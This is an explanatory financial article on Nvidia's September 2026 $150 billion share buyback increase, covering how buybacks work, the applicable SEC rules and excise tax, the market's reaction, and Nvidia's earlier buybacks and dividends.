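# Nvidia's $150 billion share buyback increase of September 2026

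## How a share buyback works

A share buyback, or repurchase, is a company's purchase of its own shares. When the company cancels the shares it buys, each remaining share represents ownership of a larger part of the company. Buybacks are one of the two main ways a listed company distributes cash to its shareholders. The other is the dividend, a payment to every shareholder in proportion to the shares they hold. On September 28, 2026, the chip designer Nvidia announced that its board had approved an additional $150 billion for buybacks, which the company called the largest increase ever, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia's board increases chipmaker's share buyback plan by $150 billion* (2026).

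Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. It became known for GPUs used in video games, but most of its revenue now comes from data centers that train and run AI models. It often sells whole systems, such as one described in its annual report that joins 72 GPUs to 36 general-purpose processors. Its customers include AI laboratories, startups and the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, including $89.0 billion from data centers. The company's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on January 25, 2026, the July quarter was the second of fiscal 2027, and fiscal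 2028 will end on January 30, 2028.

### Dividends and buybacks

When a company pays a dividend, every shareholder receives money and, in the US, generally owes tax on it. In a buyback, only shareholders who sell receive money, and they owe tax only on their gain. The remaining shareholders owe nothing for now and own a larger fraction of the company. Buybacks are therefore taxed more lightly than dividends, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *The 1% Excise Tax on Stock Repurchases (Buybacks)* (2023).

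Companies tend to keep dividends steady and raise them slowly, while buybacks rise and fall with the economy. Firms in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, spent $589 billion on buybacks in 2007 and $137 billion in 2009, according to *Stock Buyback Motivations and Consequences*, a research review by Chen and Obizhaeva (2022). A study covered in the review, by Jagannathan, Stephens and Weisbach, found that companies fund dividends from cash flows that look permanent and buybacks largely from temporary ones.

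### Permission, purchase and retirement

News reports of a buyback often run together a permission, a purchase and a cancellation that can lie years apart.

In a repurchase authorization, the board of directors lets management spend up to a stated sum on the company's own shares. The company spends nothing at this point. The usual kind of program gives it "the option, but not the obligation, to buy back shares", as Chen and Obizhaeva put it, and many companies leave the option partly or wholly unused. Stephens and Weisbach estimated in 1998 that the median US program was less than half completed. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen found that 24% of US programs between 1985 and 2012 led to no purchases in the fiscal year of the announcement. These figures are old and cover many companies, so they are a poor guide to any single large company that regularly buys back shares.

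*The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2007) describes regulators' fear that insiders would exploit ordinary investors by announcing buybacks that companies did not complete. US companies must now report their actual purchases in a table, set out under *Purchases of equity securities by the issuer and affiliated purchasers* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. For each month, the table lists the number of shares bought, the average price, the number bought under announced programs and the amount still available to spend, called the remaining authorization. Purchases reduce the remaining authorization, and the board can vote to increase it. Bonaimé found that after the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, tightened disclosure rules, companies became about a quarter less likely to announce a program, and completion rates rose.

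After a company buys back shares, it either retires them, which cancels them permanently, or holds them as treasury stock. In both cases the shares carry no votes and receive no dividends. The company may later reissue treasury shares, for instance to employees.

### How a company makes the purchases

Most buybacks take place on the open market, where the company's broker buys shares from any willing seller. Companies rarely did this before 1982, because a company buying large amounts of its own stock risked a charge of manipulating the price. That year the SEC adopted Rule 10b-18, a "safe harbor" under which a company that stays within set limits is not liable for manipulation solely because of the manner, timing, price or volume of its purchases. The value of US repurchases tripled within a year.

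In the rule's text the SEC (2022) sets four conditions, and a company that breaks any one of them loses the protection for all of that day's purchases:

- It must use a single broker for the purchases it seeks out that day.
- It may not make the day's opening purchase or buy in the last 10 minutes of regular trading (30 minutes for thinly traded shares).
- It may not pay more than the highest independent bid or the last independent sale price, whichever is higher.
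- It may not buy more than 25% of the average daily trading volume of the previous four weeks, though once a week it may make one large block purchase instead.

The price condition is meant to keep a company from pushing up the market price of its shares. In an example from the SEC's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 10b-18* (2017), the best bid is $10.10, the last sale was at $10.15 and sellers are asking $10.20, so the company may pay up to $10.15. The volume condition makes large programs slow. If 40,000 of a company's shares trade on an average day, it can buy 10,000 a day, so buying a million shares takes 100 trading days, or nearly five months. Compliance is voluntary, and a company that buys outside the limits has not necessarily broken the law. A company that stays within them can still be liable if it buys while holding important information that the public lacks.

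Rule 10b5-1 addresses that second danger, insider trading. A company knows its quarterly results before investors do, so many companies stop buying for a time. The rule lets a company continue if it adopts a written plan or gives its broker binding instructions while it has no inside information. Purchases can then go ahead even if the company later learns something important. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) made directors and officers wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan of their own and trading under it. The SEC had also proposed a 30-day wait for companies but dropped it after many of them objected, though companies must still act in good faith.

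A company that wants to buy back shares faster can arrange an accelerated repurchase with a bank. It pays the bank, which borrows shares from large investors and delivers them at once, so the share count falls immediately. Over the following weeks or months, the bank buys shares on the market and returns them to the lenders. Because these deals are private contracts, the safe harbor covers neither the company's purchase nor the bank's later buying.

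Companies can also negotiate a purchase from one large shareholder, or make a tender offer, which invites all shareholders to sell on stated terms. A tender offer commits the company to buy, so investors respond more strongly to it than to an open-market program. Comment and Jarrell compared announcements from 1984 to 1989 and found that share prices rose by 11.9% on average after fixed-price tender offers, against 2.3% after open-market programs.

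### The excise tax

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 made US public companies pay a 1% tax on their buybacks. The tax is based on the market value of the shares a company bought during its tax year. For shares bought on an exchange, that is the price on the day of the trade, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Corporate Stock Repurchase Excise Tax* (2025). The company subtracts certain exempt transactions, and also the value of any stock it issued that year, under what the law firm Cooley calls the netting rule in *IRS Finalizes Regulations on Stock Buyback Excise Tax* (2025). A company that buys $20 million of shares and issues $8 million to its staff pays 1% of $12 million, or $120,000. The tax on $100 billion of purchases is at most $1 billion, which is a small deterrent.

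### A worked example

Alder, a hypothetical maker of garden pumps, has 10 million shares. Its pump business earns $9.4 million a year after tax, and investors value that business at $180 million. Alder also has $20 million in spare cash, which earns 4% interest, or 3% ($0.6 million a year) after tax. Total profit is $10 million a year, so earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) are $1.00. The company is worth $200 million, or $20 a share.

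Alder now spends the $20 million on its own shares at $20 each and retires the million shares it gets.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spare cash | $20 million | none |
| Yearly profit | $10.0 million | $9.4 million |
| Shares | 10 million | 9 million |
| Earnings per share | $1.00 | $1.04 |
| Value of the company | $200 million | $180 million |
| Value per share | $20.00 | $20.00 |

Earnings per share have risen by 4.4%, but nobody is richer. This example leaves out the excise tax, which would reduce the value of each share by about two cents. If Alder had paid a $2 dividend instead, each share would have fallen to $18 and its owner would have received $2 in cash, for the same total of $20. The Congressional Research Service (2022) also says that, in theory, a buyback reduces the share count and leaves the share price unchanged. It notes that prices do tend to rise in practice, perhaps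 simply because the company adds to the demand for its shares.

The buyback raises Alder's earnings per share but leaves each share worth $20, because the remaining business is valued at a lower multiple of earnings. Before the buyback, Alder's cash was worth 33 times what it earned, because cash is safe and earns little, and its pump business was worth about 19 times what it earned. Together they were worth 20 times Alder's total earnings. After the buyback, only the pump business is left, and about 19 times the slightly higher earnings per share is again $20.

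Whether earnings per share go up at all depends on what the cash was earning. Let E be profit, N the number of shares, P the price paid, C the cash spent and r the after-tax return on that cash. After the buyback profit is E − rC, and the number of shares is N − C/P. Earnings per share rise if

(E − rC) / (N − C/P) > E / N

Multiplying out gives NE − NrC > NE − EC/P. The NE terms cancel, and dividing what is left by −NC, which reverses the inequality, gives

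(E/N) / P > r

The left side is the earnings yield, which is earnings per share divided by the share price. Alder's was 5%, above the 3% its cash earned, so earnings per share rose. If the shares had cost $50, the yield would have been 2%, the $20 million would have bought only 400,000 shares, and earnings per share would have fallen to 98 cents. If a company borrows to buy back shares, r is the after-tax interest rate on the loan. The excise tax has little effect here because it raises the required yield from r to at most 1.01r.

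This is an easy test to pass when interest rates are low, and it leaves out what the shares are worth.

### Who gains depends on the price

Suppose Alder's shares are worth $20 but trade at a different price on the day it buys them. The $20 million then buys more or fewer shares than it would at $20, and value moves between the shareholders who sell and those who keep their shares.

| Price paid | Shares bought | Earnings per share afterward | Value of each remaining share | Who gains |
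|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 1.25 million | $1.07 | $20.57 | Remaining holders, $5 million |
| $20 | 1 million | $1.04 | $20.00 | Nobody |
| $25 | 0.8 million | $1.02 | $19.57 | Sellers, $4 million |

At $25, earnings per share still rise, but each remaining share loses 43 cents of value. The algebra has the same form as before, except that the return on cash drops out. If V is what the whole company is really worth, each remaining share is worth (V − C) / (N − C/P). That exceeds V/N only when P is below V/N, which means the company pays less for its shares than they are worth.

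The investor Warren Buffett's rule, quoted by Chen and Obizhaeva, is that a company should buy back shares only when it has ample money for its business and its stock sells well below a conservative estimate of its value. That value can't be looked up. In one survey, 86.4% of executives named a low share price as an important reason for buying, and some evidence suggests they do buy when shares are underpriced. Peyer and Vermaelen studied 3,481 US programs from 1991 to 2001 and found that the shares had fallen by 9% on average in the six months before the announcement, then beat their benchmark by 24% over the next four years. Lee, Park and Pearson found a weaker pattern after 2001. Companies as a group also buy most in booms, which is evidence against their being good at spotting underpriced shares.

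### Shares paid to employees

Many companies, especially technology companies, pay staff partly in shares. This stock compensation adds to the number of shares, while a buyback reduces it. Suppose Alder issues 400,000 shares to its staff in the year of its $20 million buyback at $20 a share, and that its $9.4 million profit is calculated after deducting the cost of this pay. The new shares offset 400,000 of the million it bought, so it ends the year with 9.4 million shares instead of 9 million. Earnings per share are exactly $1.00, the same as before the buyback, even though the company has spent all its spare cash.

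Nvidia's employees received shares worth $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024, $15.1 billion in fiscal 2025 and $22.2 billion in fiscal 2026, measured on the days they became entitled to them, according to the filing reproduced in edgar.tools' *Stock-Based Compensation* (2026). These values depend on the share price, so the increase does not necessarily mean that Nvidia issued more shares each year. The fiscal 2026 figure is more than half of the $41.1 billion that Nvidia returned to shareholders through buybacks and dividends that year (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia had 24.2 billion shares outstanding on May 15, 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). To reduce that number by 1%, it has to buy back 242 million shares, plus one more for every share it issues to employees.

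## What Nvidia's board approved in September 2026

Nvidia announced the increase on Monday, September 28, before US stock markets opened. The board added $150 billion to its existing buyback program, as Moadel reports in *NVIDIA Rises 2% as Board Authorizes Record $150B Buyback Increase* (2026). This raised the remaining authorization to $235 billion. The previous record was Apple's $110 billion approval in 2024, according to *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record $150 billion*, a Reuters report that the Utah news outlet KSL ran. About 84% of S&P 500 companies had a market value (share price times shares outstanding) smaller than the increase alone.

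Nvidia had about $99.0 billion of buyback authorization left on July 26, according to its quarterly results (NVIDIA, 2026). The board's $150 billion increase would have brought that to $249 billion, but the remaining authorization in September was about $235 billion. Nvidia presumably spent the $14 billion difference on its own shares in the nine weeks between the two dates. That would mean the board raised the limit with about $85 billion still unspent, enough for another year of buying at that rate. The board had also added $80 billion on May 18 (NVIDIA, 2026).

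The timetable is new. Nvidia said it expects to carry out the buybacks by the end of fiscal 2028, on January 30, 2028. This is a forecast, not a deadline, and neither the Associated Press nor Reuters mentions an expiry date. To meet it, Nvidia would have to spend $235 billion in 70 weeks, or about $3.4 billion a week, more than double the roughly $1.5 billion a week it had apparently spent over the previous nine weeks.

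That pace looks feasible. It comes to about $700 million a day over about 340 trading days, or about 3 million shares a day at the late-September price. To stay within the SEC's safe harbor, a company can buy no more than 25% of its average daily trading volume. Nvidia would therefore need an average volume of at least 12 million shares, and its normal volume is many times that.

Nvidia ended the July quarter with $22.44 billion in cash and cash equivalents, less than a tenth of the remaining $235 billion authorization. Even with the other investments it could sell, it would have to pay for much of the buyback from future earnings. Spread evenly, the buyback would take about $44 billion a quarter, roughly three-quarters of the $59.69 billion profit that the Associated Press reported for the July quarter.

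Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and then chief executive, attributed the company's growth to a shift toward AI and accelerated computing, which uses specialized chips such as GPUs for heavy calculation. He said Nvidia generated enough cash both to invest in the technology and to return capital to shareholders. He also said the decision "reflects our confidence in the long-term opportunity ahead", but did not say that the shares were cheap.

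### The reported dividend increase

The Russian technology site ServerNews reported in *Дженсен Хуанг уверен в завтрашнем дне* ("Jensen Huang is confident about tomorrow", 2026) that Nvidia also planned to raise its quarterly dividend of 25 cents a share, but gave no amount or date for the increase. ServerNews drew on Nvidia's release and an article by the technology site SiliconANGLE, and it is unclear which of them the claim came from. The Associated Press and Reuters, which both quoted Huang's statement, reported no such plan.

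Nvidia had not acted on any such plan by late November. The dividend it declared that month, payable on December 23, was again $0.25 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Approves $150 Billion Buyback Ahead of Huang's Congressional Hearings* (2026). The $150 billion that the article presents as a new approval appears to be the one from September.

At 25 cents a quarter, the dividend costs Nvidia about $24 billion a year and yields about 0.4% on a share bought at $229. If Nvidia had paid out the whole $235 billion as dividends, each share would have received about $9.70. The company has chosen to return most of the cash through buybacks, which it can cut more easily than dividends.

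### What $235 billion buys

Moadel gives a price of $229.25 a share on the morning of the announcement. At that price, $235 billion buys 1.025 billion shares. This is about 4.2% of Nvidia's 24.2 billion shares. If total profit stays the same and there are 4.2% fewer shares, earnings per share rise by

1 / (1 − 0.0424) − 1 = 4.4%

The new $150 billion accounts for 654 million of those shares, or 2.7% of the company, and would by itself raise earnings per share by 2.8%. Because the authorization is in dollars, the actual number of shares will depend on the prices Nvidia pays, which will vary.

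| Average price paid | Shares bought with $235 billion | Part of 24.2 billion shares | Gross rise in earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | 1.31 billion | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| $229.25 | 1.03 billion | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| $300 | 0.78 billion | 3.2% | 3.3% |

These are gross effects, because they ignore what the cash would otherwise have earned. Reuters put Nvidia's shares at about 16.5 times the earnings that analysts expected over the next 12 months. This ratio is the forward earnings multiple, and at $229.25 it implies expected earnings of about $13.90 a share, or $336 billion in total. If Nvidia could have earned 3% after tax on the $235 billion, as the hypothetical company Alder did on its spare cash, it gives up about $7 billion a year. The rise in earnings per share is then

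(1 − 7.05/336) / (1 − 0.0424) − 1 = 2.2%

So roughly half the gross gain disappears. The rest arrives slowly, because earnings per share are calculated using the average number of shares over the year. Purchases in January 2028 would barely affect earnings per share for fiscal 2028 and would count in full only in fiscal 2029.

Nvidia also gives shares to employees, which would partly offset the buyback's reduction in the share count. At the fiscal 2026 rate of $22.2 billion a year, employees would receive about $30 billion of stock by the end of January 2028, or about 130 million shares at $229.25 each. The number of shares outstanding would then fall by about 900 million, or 3.7%, instead of 4.2%. Employees would receive these shares with or without the buyback, so issuing them doesn't change how many shares the buyback removes.

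The excise tax on the full amount would be at most $2.35 billion, or about $2.05 billion after Nvidia subtracts the shares it issues to employees. Nvidia's revenue is more than $1 billion a day, so the tax would equal about two days of revenue.

These effects are all small compared with the revenue growth of about 70% that Nvidia forecast in August for fiscal 2028. An investor who misjudges that growth by a few percentage points makes an error as large as the buyback's entire effect on earnings per share.

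### The market's reaction

Nvidia's shares were up 2% before the opening bell, according to Moadel, and the Associated Press reported them up 2.3% later in the morning. Other chip stocks fell. Advanced Micro Devices, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, was down 1%, and Broadcom, which designs custom chips for large AI customers, was down 0.5%. A fund that tracks semiconductor companies fell 1%, and one that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index fell 0.6%.

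Moadel describes the reaction as muted, given a record announcement. The rise was only 2%, but it added around $110 billion to Nvidia's market value, which was about $5.5 trillion at that price. As the Alder example showed, even a very large buyback at a fair price doesn't necessarily move the share price. Any rise has to come from something else, such as new information about the company, a belief that the shares were too cheap, or extra demand from the company's own purchases.

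Comparing Nvidia with other chip companies helps a little in identifying the cause of its rise. If good news about AI demand in general had driven it, AMD and Broadcom would probably have risen too. Nvidia beat the semiconductor fund by about 3 percentage points, and since such funds usually hold Nvidia shares, the gap with the rest of the sector was slightly wider. This suggests the cause was news about Nvidia in particular, and the buyback is the obvious candidate. But one stock's move on one morning is limited evidence, and Nvidia's price often moves by 2% with no announcement. If investors already expected a larger buyback, they would have bid up the price in advance, and the day's rise would understate the effect.

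The price Nvidia was paying for its shares drew as much attention as the size of the program. Reuters, citing LSEG data, reported that the shares traded at 16.5 times forward earnings, the lowest multiple since January 2015, compared with a 15-year average of 30. The multiple had fallen even though the shares had risen by more than 20% since the start of the year, because analysts' earnings forecasts had risen even faster.

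A multiple this low can mean that the shares are cheap. At 30 times the same expected earnings, a share would cost about $417. It can also mean that investors do not believe the earnings will last. Some analysts told Reuters they took it as a sign that profit growth would slow. If Nvidia's profits turn out 45% below the forecasts, a buyer who paid 16.5 times expected earnings will have paid 30 times actual earnings.

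Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, forecast 70% sales growth for fiscal 2028 when Wall Street was expecting 40%, according to ServerNews. If she is right, revenue that year will be about a fifth higher than under the Wall Street forecast. If Nvidia's managers believe her forecast, they have a reason to think the shares are underpriced.

### Three explanations of the decision

Like Huang, Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, attributed the buyback to confidence in the future. He told Reuters that the AI buildout would not continue at its current pace forever, but that Nvidia was signaling confidence that demand for its products "has staying power". He also thought Nvidia was generating enough cash to invest heavily and reward shareholders at the same time. Hoffman (2026), in *Nvidia adds $150 billion to its historic stock buyback*, calls the plan Huang's bet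 that Nvidia can do both. Hoffman contrasts this with other large technology companies that have had to choose, such as Alphabet, which had bought back no shares so far in 2026.

Moadel reads the increase as a statement by the board about what the stock is worth, because Nvidia already had plenty of buyback authorization left and chip stocks were falling.

In May, Nvidia added $80 billion to its buybacks and raised its dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents. Wall Street tends to see large increases like these as a tacit admission that a company is "running out of places to invest profitably", according to Axios' *Nvidia announces a shower of cash* (2026). Axios was writing about the May increase, but the argument applies more strongly to September's, which is nearly twice as large.

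The three explanations are compatible. A company can be confident of its sales, think its shares are cheap and still have more cash than it can usefully spend. Having spare cash doesn't necessarily mean a company lacks good projects. One that earns $60 billion in a quarter may have many excellent projects, pay for them all and still have tens of billions left. Evidence that Nvidia was turning down good projects to pay for buybacks would count against it, but the size of an authorization can't show whether it was doing so.

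The form of the payout weakens the confidence explanation. Companies tend to reserve dividends for cash flows they expect to last. If Nvidia's directors were sure that demand would last, a large increase in the regular dividend would have shown it more convincingly, because cutting a dividend later is more embarrassing than leaving a buyback unfinished. The directors may have been confident and still preferred a buyback for tax reasons or because they thought the shares were undervalued. But the choice of a buyback is not evidence that the cash will keep coming.

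Economists who study signals ask whether a company without good news could easily send the same signal. A board that privately expected demand to weaken could also vote for $150 billion, since the vote spends no money. Actual purchases are a better signal because the company spends cash, and its remaining shareholders lose money if the shares are overpriced. The forecast for January 2028 also adds some information, because Nvidia must publish its monthly purchases. Investors will be able to see if it falls behind, and its managers would have to explain why.

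Later evidence could help distinguish between the explanations. If the directors are acting mainly on the share price, Nvidia should buy back shares faster when the price falls and more slowly when it rises. A large increase in the regular dividend would suggest that the directors expect the cash flow to last. If Nvidia is running out of good investments, its spending on research, supply and acquisitions should grow more slowly than its cash flow.

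### What studies of other companies found

*Market Underreaction to Open Market Share Repurchases* (1995), by Ikenberry, Lakonishok and Vermaelen, is the best-known study of buyback announcements. It covers 1,239 open-market programs that US companies announced between 1980 and 1990. In the days around the announcement, share prices rose on average by about 3.5% more than the market. Over the next four years, the shares returned 12.1% more, or a little under 3% a year, than those of companies of similar size and book-to-market ratio (the accounting value of net assets divided by market value). The three researchers took this to mean that companies announced buybacks when their shares were underpriced, and that investors were slow to believe them.

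A sample of that size can reveal an effect that is smaller than the noise in one company's share price. Suppose that an ordinary share moves up or down by about 5% relative to the market over a few days for reasons unrelated to buybacks. Averaged over 1,239 independent announcements, that noise shrinks by a factor of about 35, the square root of 1,239, to around 0.14 percentage points. An average rise of 3.5% stands out clearly against it. Nvidia's 2% is in the same range as the averages in these studies, but it is too small to distinguish from the noise in a single share.

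The long-run result is harder to apply to Nvidia. The gains were concentrated in "value" stocks, those with a high book-to-market ratio, which beat their comparison group by 45.3% over the four years. Ikenberry and colleagues found no reliable outperformance for "glamour" stocks, those with low ratios. Nvidia looks cheap relative to its expected earnings, but it counts as a glamour stock by their measure because its market value is many times the net assets in its accounts.

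Such gains may no longer exist. The pattern was weaker after 2001, perhaps partly because investors can read the research and buy sooner. Four-year returns also depend heavily on the choice of comparison group, since a small yearly error in the shares' expected return builds up over the period.

Manconi, Peyer and Vermaelen studied buybacks outside the United States in *Are Buybacks Good for Long-Term Shareholder Value?* (2019), using data from 31 countries. They too found that shares on average did better than expected both around the announcement and over the following years. This makes it less likely that the earlier American result was particular to one market in one decade. It also weakens the common criticism that managers use buybacks to lift the price briefly at long-term shareholders' expense, because the shares should then have done badly later. But this is an average over thousands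 of mostly much smaller companies. Many individual buybacks could still have gone badly, and the average offers little guidance on a company worth $5.5 trillion.

Stephens and Weisbach's *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998), the study most relevant to Nvidia's timetable, covers 450 US programs from 1981 to 1990. Within three years, companies bought an average of 74% to 82% of the shares they had announced, depending on the method of estimation. More than half bought the full number, while about a tenth bought less than 5% of it. At the average rate, Nvidia would buy $174 billion to $193 billion of its shares over the same period.

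There are reasons to expect Nvidia to do better than the average company of the 1980s. It was already buying about $1.5 billion of shares a week, it has named a date, and it has to disclose its purchases in more detail than companies had to then. But it has given itself 16 months, less than half the time Stephens and Weisbach allowed.

The two economists also found that companies bought back more shares after their share price had fallen, and more when their cash flow was high. At many companies both can happen at once, for instance when a falling market lowers the share price of a business that is still doing well. Nvidia depends so heavily on spending on AI chips that a serious fall in its share price might well come with a fall in that spending, which would leave it with less cash for buybacks when its shares were cheapest.

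## Nvidia's earlier buybacks and dividends

Nvidia has bought back shares since 2004, with two three-year breaks. Its first program allowed it to spend up to $300 million, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2004). By May 2007, it had spent $613.1 million and announced another program of up to $1 billion, according to a press release reposted on a hardware forum as Apoptosis's *NVIDIA Announces $1 Billion Stock Repurchase Program* (2007).

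According to Equibles, a website that compiles company filings, Nvidia spent $553 million on buybacks in fiscal 2008 and $424 million in fiscal 2009, then nothing for three years after the financial crisis. It resumed with $100 million in fiscal 2013, spent between $587 million and $909 million in each of the next five years, and reached $1.58 billion in fiscal 2019. It bought back no shares in fiscal 2020, 2021 and 2022.

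The second break coincided with two large acquisition attempts. Nvidia agreed to buy the networking company Mellanox in March 2019 and the chip designer Arm in September 2020. It completed the Mellanox purchase but abandoned the Arm deal, at a cost of $1.35 billion in fiscal 2023, according to NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023). Nvidia may plausibly have taken the break to save cash for acquisitions. It kept paying its small dividend of about $400 million a year throughout.

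Nvidia spent $10.04 billion buying back its own shares in fiscal 2023, more than in all previous years combined. It generated only about $3.8 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on long-lived assets) that year, so most of the money came from savings.

Nvidia split each share into ten in June 2024 (NVIDIA, 2024), and all share counts and prices below are adjusted for the split. Before fiscal 2023, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion to buy back about 10.4 billion shares at an average of 68 cents. That is ten times as many shares as $235 billion would buy at the late-September price.

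### The authorizations from 2023 to 2026

The amounts grew quickly once sales of AI chips rose sharply. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) adds $25 billion to share buyback program* (2023) and *Nvidia announces $50 billion stock buyback* (2024) report the first two increases in the table below, and Nvidia's filings report the other two. The unspent amounts come mainly from OpenCapital's *Share Repurchase Authorization Limit*. The last column shows the unspent amount divided by what Nvidia had spent on buybacks in the latest quarter.

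| Board approval | Amount added | Unspent at the end of the previous quarter | Quarters of buying left |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $25 billion | $4.0 billion | 1.2 |
| August 2024 | $50 billion | $7.5 billion | 1.1 |
| August 2025 | $60 billion | $14.7 billion | 1.5 |
| May 2026 | $80 billion | $38.5 billion | 1.9 |

When the board increased the buyback in August 2023 and August 2024, Nvidia had only enough authorization left for about one quarter of purchases. It had enough for nearly two quarters by May 2026 and more than four by September. The September increase was therefore much less urgent than the earlier ones, which makes it more plausible that the directors wanted to send a message.

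These figures are also a better guide to whether Nvidia will finish than the old studies of other companies. Nvidia had $29 billion available after the August 2023 increase and $57.5 billion after the August 2024 increase, and each time it spent 74% within a year. At that rate, it would spend almost all of the $235 billion in the 16 months to January 2028. The September timetable therefore requires no faster a pace, relative to the amount available, than Nvidia had already managed twice. But the dollar amount is several times larger, and past buying can't show that Nvidia will have the cash.

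The last two increases before September have no expiry date, whereas the authorization that Nvidia held in January 2023 ran only until that December.

### What Nvidia bought and what it paid

This table combines figures from the 2023 report, NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) and the quarterly filing for April 2026. Amounts from fiscal 2024 onward include the excise tax.

| Fiscal year | Spent on buybacks | Shares bought | Average cost per share | Shares outstanding at the end |
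|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | none | n/a | 24.50 billion |
| 2021 | none | none | n/a | 24.79 billion |
| 2022 | none | none | n/a | 25.06 billion |
| 2023 | $10.0 billion | 630 million | $16 | 24.66 billion |
| 2024 | $9.7 billion | 211 million | $46 | 24.64 billion |
| 2025 | $34.0 billion | 310 million | $110 | 24.48 billion |
| 2026 | $40.4 billion | 282 million | $143 | 24.30 billion |
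| 2027, first quarter | $20.2 billion | 108 million | $186 | 24.22 billion |

Nvidia spent four times as much on buybacks in fiscal 2026 as in fiscal 2023 and got fewer than half as many shares. Like companies in general, it has bought most when business was booming and its shares were expensive by past standards. Its purchases still look good in hindsight, because the average price it paid in each year was below the $229.25 at which the shares traded on September 28. The 630 million shares it bought for $10 billion in fiscal 2023 would have cost $144 billion that morning. But anyone's purchases of Nvidia shares in those years would look good now, and the company did not time its own especially well. It bought no shares between February and April 2023, early in a fiscal year in which the share price tripled.

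Nvidia's buying has also varied widely from quarter to quarter. In the three months to January 2026, it bought 19.5 million shares for about $3.7 billion, at monthly average prices between $179 and $199, according to NVIDIA's *Market for Registrant's Common Equity, Related Stockholder Matters and Issuer Purchases* (2026). In the next three months it bought more than five times as many shares at almost the same price, so the share price can't explain the difference. Other uses of cash may explain part of it, since Nvidia paid $13 billion in December 2025 to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hire some of its staff.

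Nvidia did most of its April-quarter buying at the end of the quarter. According to its monthly table, it bought 91.1 million shares for about $16.9 billion between March 23 and April 26, or $3.4 billion a week. It has therefore shown that it can buy at that pace for five weeks, but it would need to do so for 70 weeks to spend the $235 billion on time.

### The dividend increase of May 2026

Nvidia paid only a token dividend until 2026. It paid 0.4 cents a share each quarter through fiscal 2024 and raised this to 1 cent in 2024. Dividends totaled $974 million in fiscal 2026, about 2% of the money Nvidia returned to shareholders that year.

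In May 2026 Nvidia raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share. It had just returned about $20 billion to shareholders, a company record for one quarter, according to NVIDIA (2026). Almost all of that was buybacks. The next quarter it returned about $26 billion. The higher dividend accounted for roughly all of the $6 billion increase, and spending on buybacks hardly changed.

Before the announcement, analysts saw Nvidia's "relatively skimpy" payout, as Axios calls it, as something executives could increase to lift the share price. The shares were cheaper relative to earnings than Intel's or AMD's. Mark Lipacis of Evercore ISI pointed to Apple's larger payouts in 2016 and 2017 as a precedent for investors paying a higher multiple of earnings. Nvidia's shares "wobbled" after hours on the day of the announcement, and by September their price relative to expected earnings was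 at its lowest in more than a decade.

The May decision is better evidence of the directors' confidence than the September buyback because it raised a dividend, but it isn't strong evidence. Nvidia's free cash flow was $48.6 billion in the April quarter, and it could fall by more than four-fifths and still cover the new dividend.

### The pledge to return half of free cash flow

In June 2026 Huang pledged that Nvidia would return at least half of its free cash flow to shareholders "this year, next year, and beyond". The pledge has no end date, and the minimum amount falls if free cash flow falls. Nvidia can choose between dividends and buybacks to meet it.

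Nvidia had met this standard in only one of the three previous fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Free cash flow | Buybacks and dividends | Part returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $26.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 37% |
| 2025 | $60.7 billion | $34.5 billion | 57% |
| 2026 | $96.6 billion | $41.1 billion | 43% |
| 2027, first quarter | $48.6 billion | $19.6 billion | 40% |

Nvidia returned 46% of its free cash flow over the three full years combined. Returning half would have taken another $6.6 billion, so the pledge to return at least half was a modest increase. Meeting the September timetable would take about $44 billion a quarter in buybacks alone, far more than the pledge's minimum of $24 billion at the April quarter's free cash flow.

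When Nvidia calculates free cash flow, it subtracts its spending on property, equipment and intangible assets, but not acquisitions or stakes in other companies. In the April quarter, it bought $18.6 billion of stakes in private companies and infrastructure funds. It also doesn't subtract the taxes it pays on employees' shares, which were $2.1 billion that quarter. Nvidia has to pay for all of these from the half of free cash flow it keeps, or from savings and borrowing.

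### How much of the buying reduced the share count

Nvidia's annual reports show how much of each year's buying offset shares issued to employees. When an employee's shares vest, meaning the employee becomes entitled to them, Nvidia withholds some to cover the employee's tax bill. The share count therefore falls by the number bought plus the number withheld, minus the number issued.

| Fiscal year | Bought back | Issued | Withheld for tax | Fall in share count | Part of buying that reduced the count |
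|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 211 million | 265 million | 72 million | 18 million | 9% |
| 2025 | 310 million | 203 million | 59 million | 166 million | 54% |
| 2026 | 282 million | 160 million | 51 million | 173 million | 61% |
| 2027, first quarter | 108 million | 37 million | 12 million | 83 million | 77% |

Over the whole period Nvidia bought 911 million shares, and its share count fell by 440 million. Slightly less than half of the purchases reduced the count, and the rest offset new shares. The proportion is higher in dollars, because Nvidia made the later purchases at higher prices and a larger fraction of them reduced the count. If each year's spending is divided in the same proportion as its shares, about $59 billion of the $104 billion went toward reducing the count.

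The proportion has improved because employees get fewer shares when each share is worth more. Nvidia granted them 140 million shares in fiscal 2024 and 70 million in fiscal 2026, but the fiscal 2026 shares were worth almost twice as much in total when granted.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Nvidia issued shares during the break in fiscal 2021 and 2022 without buying any, so the count rose by 560 million. From January 2020 to January 2026, the count fell by only 0.8%, despite $94 billion of buybacks. Over those six years, 86% of the shares Nvidia bought only offset new ones. Without the buybacks, though, there would have been 5.9% more shares in January 2026.

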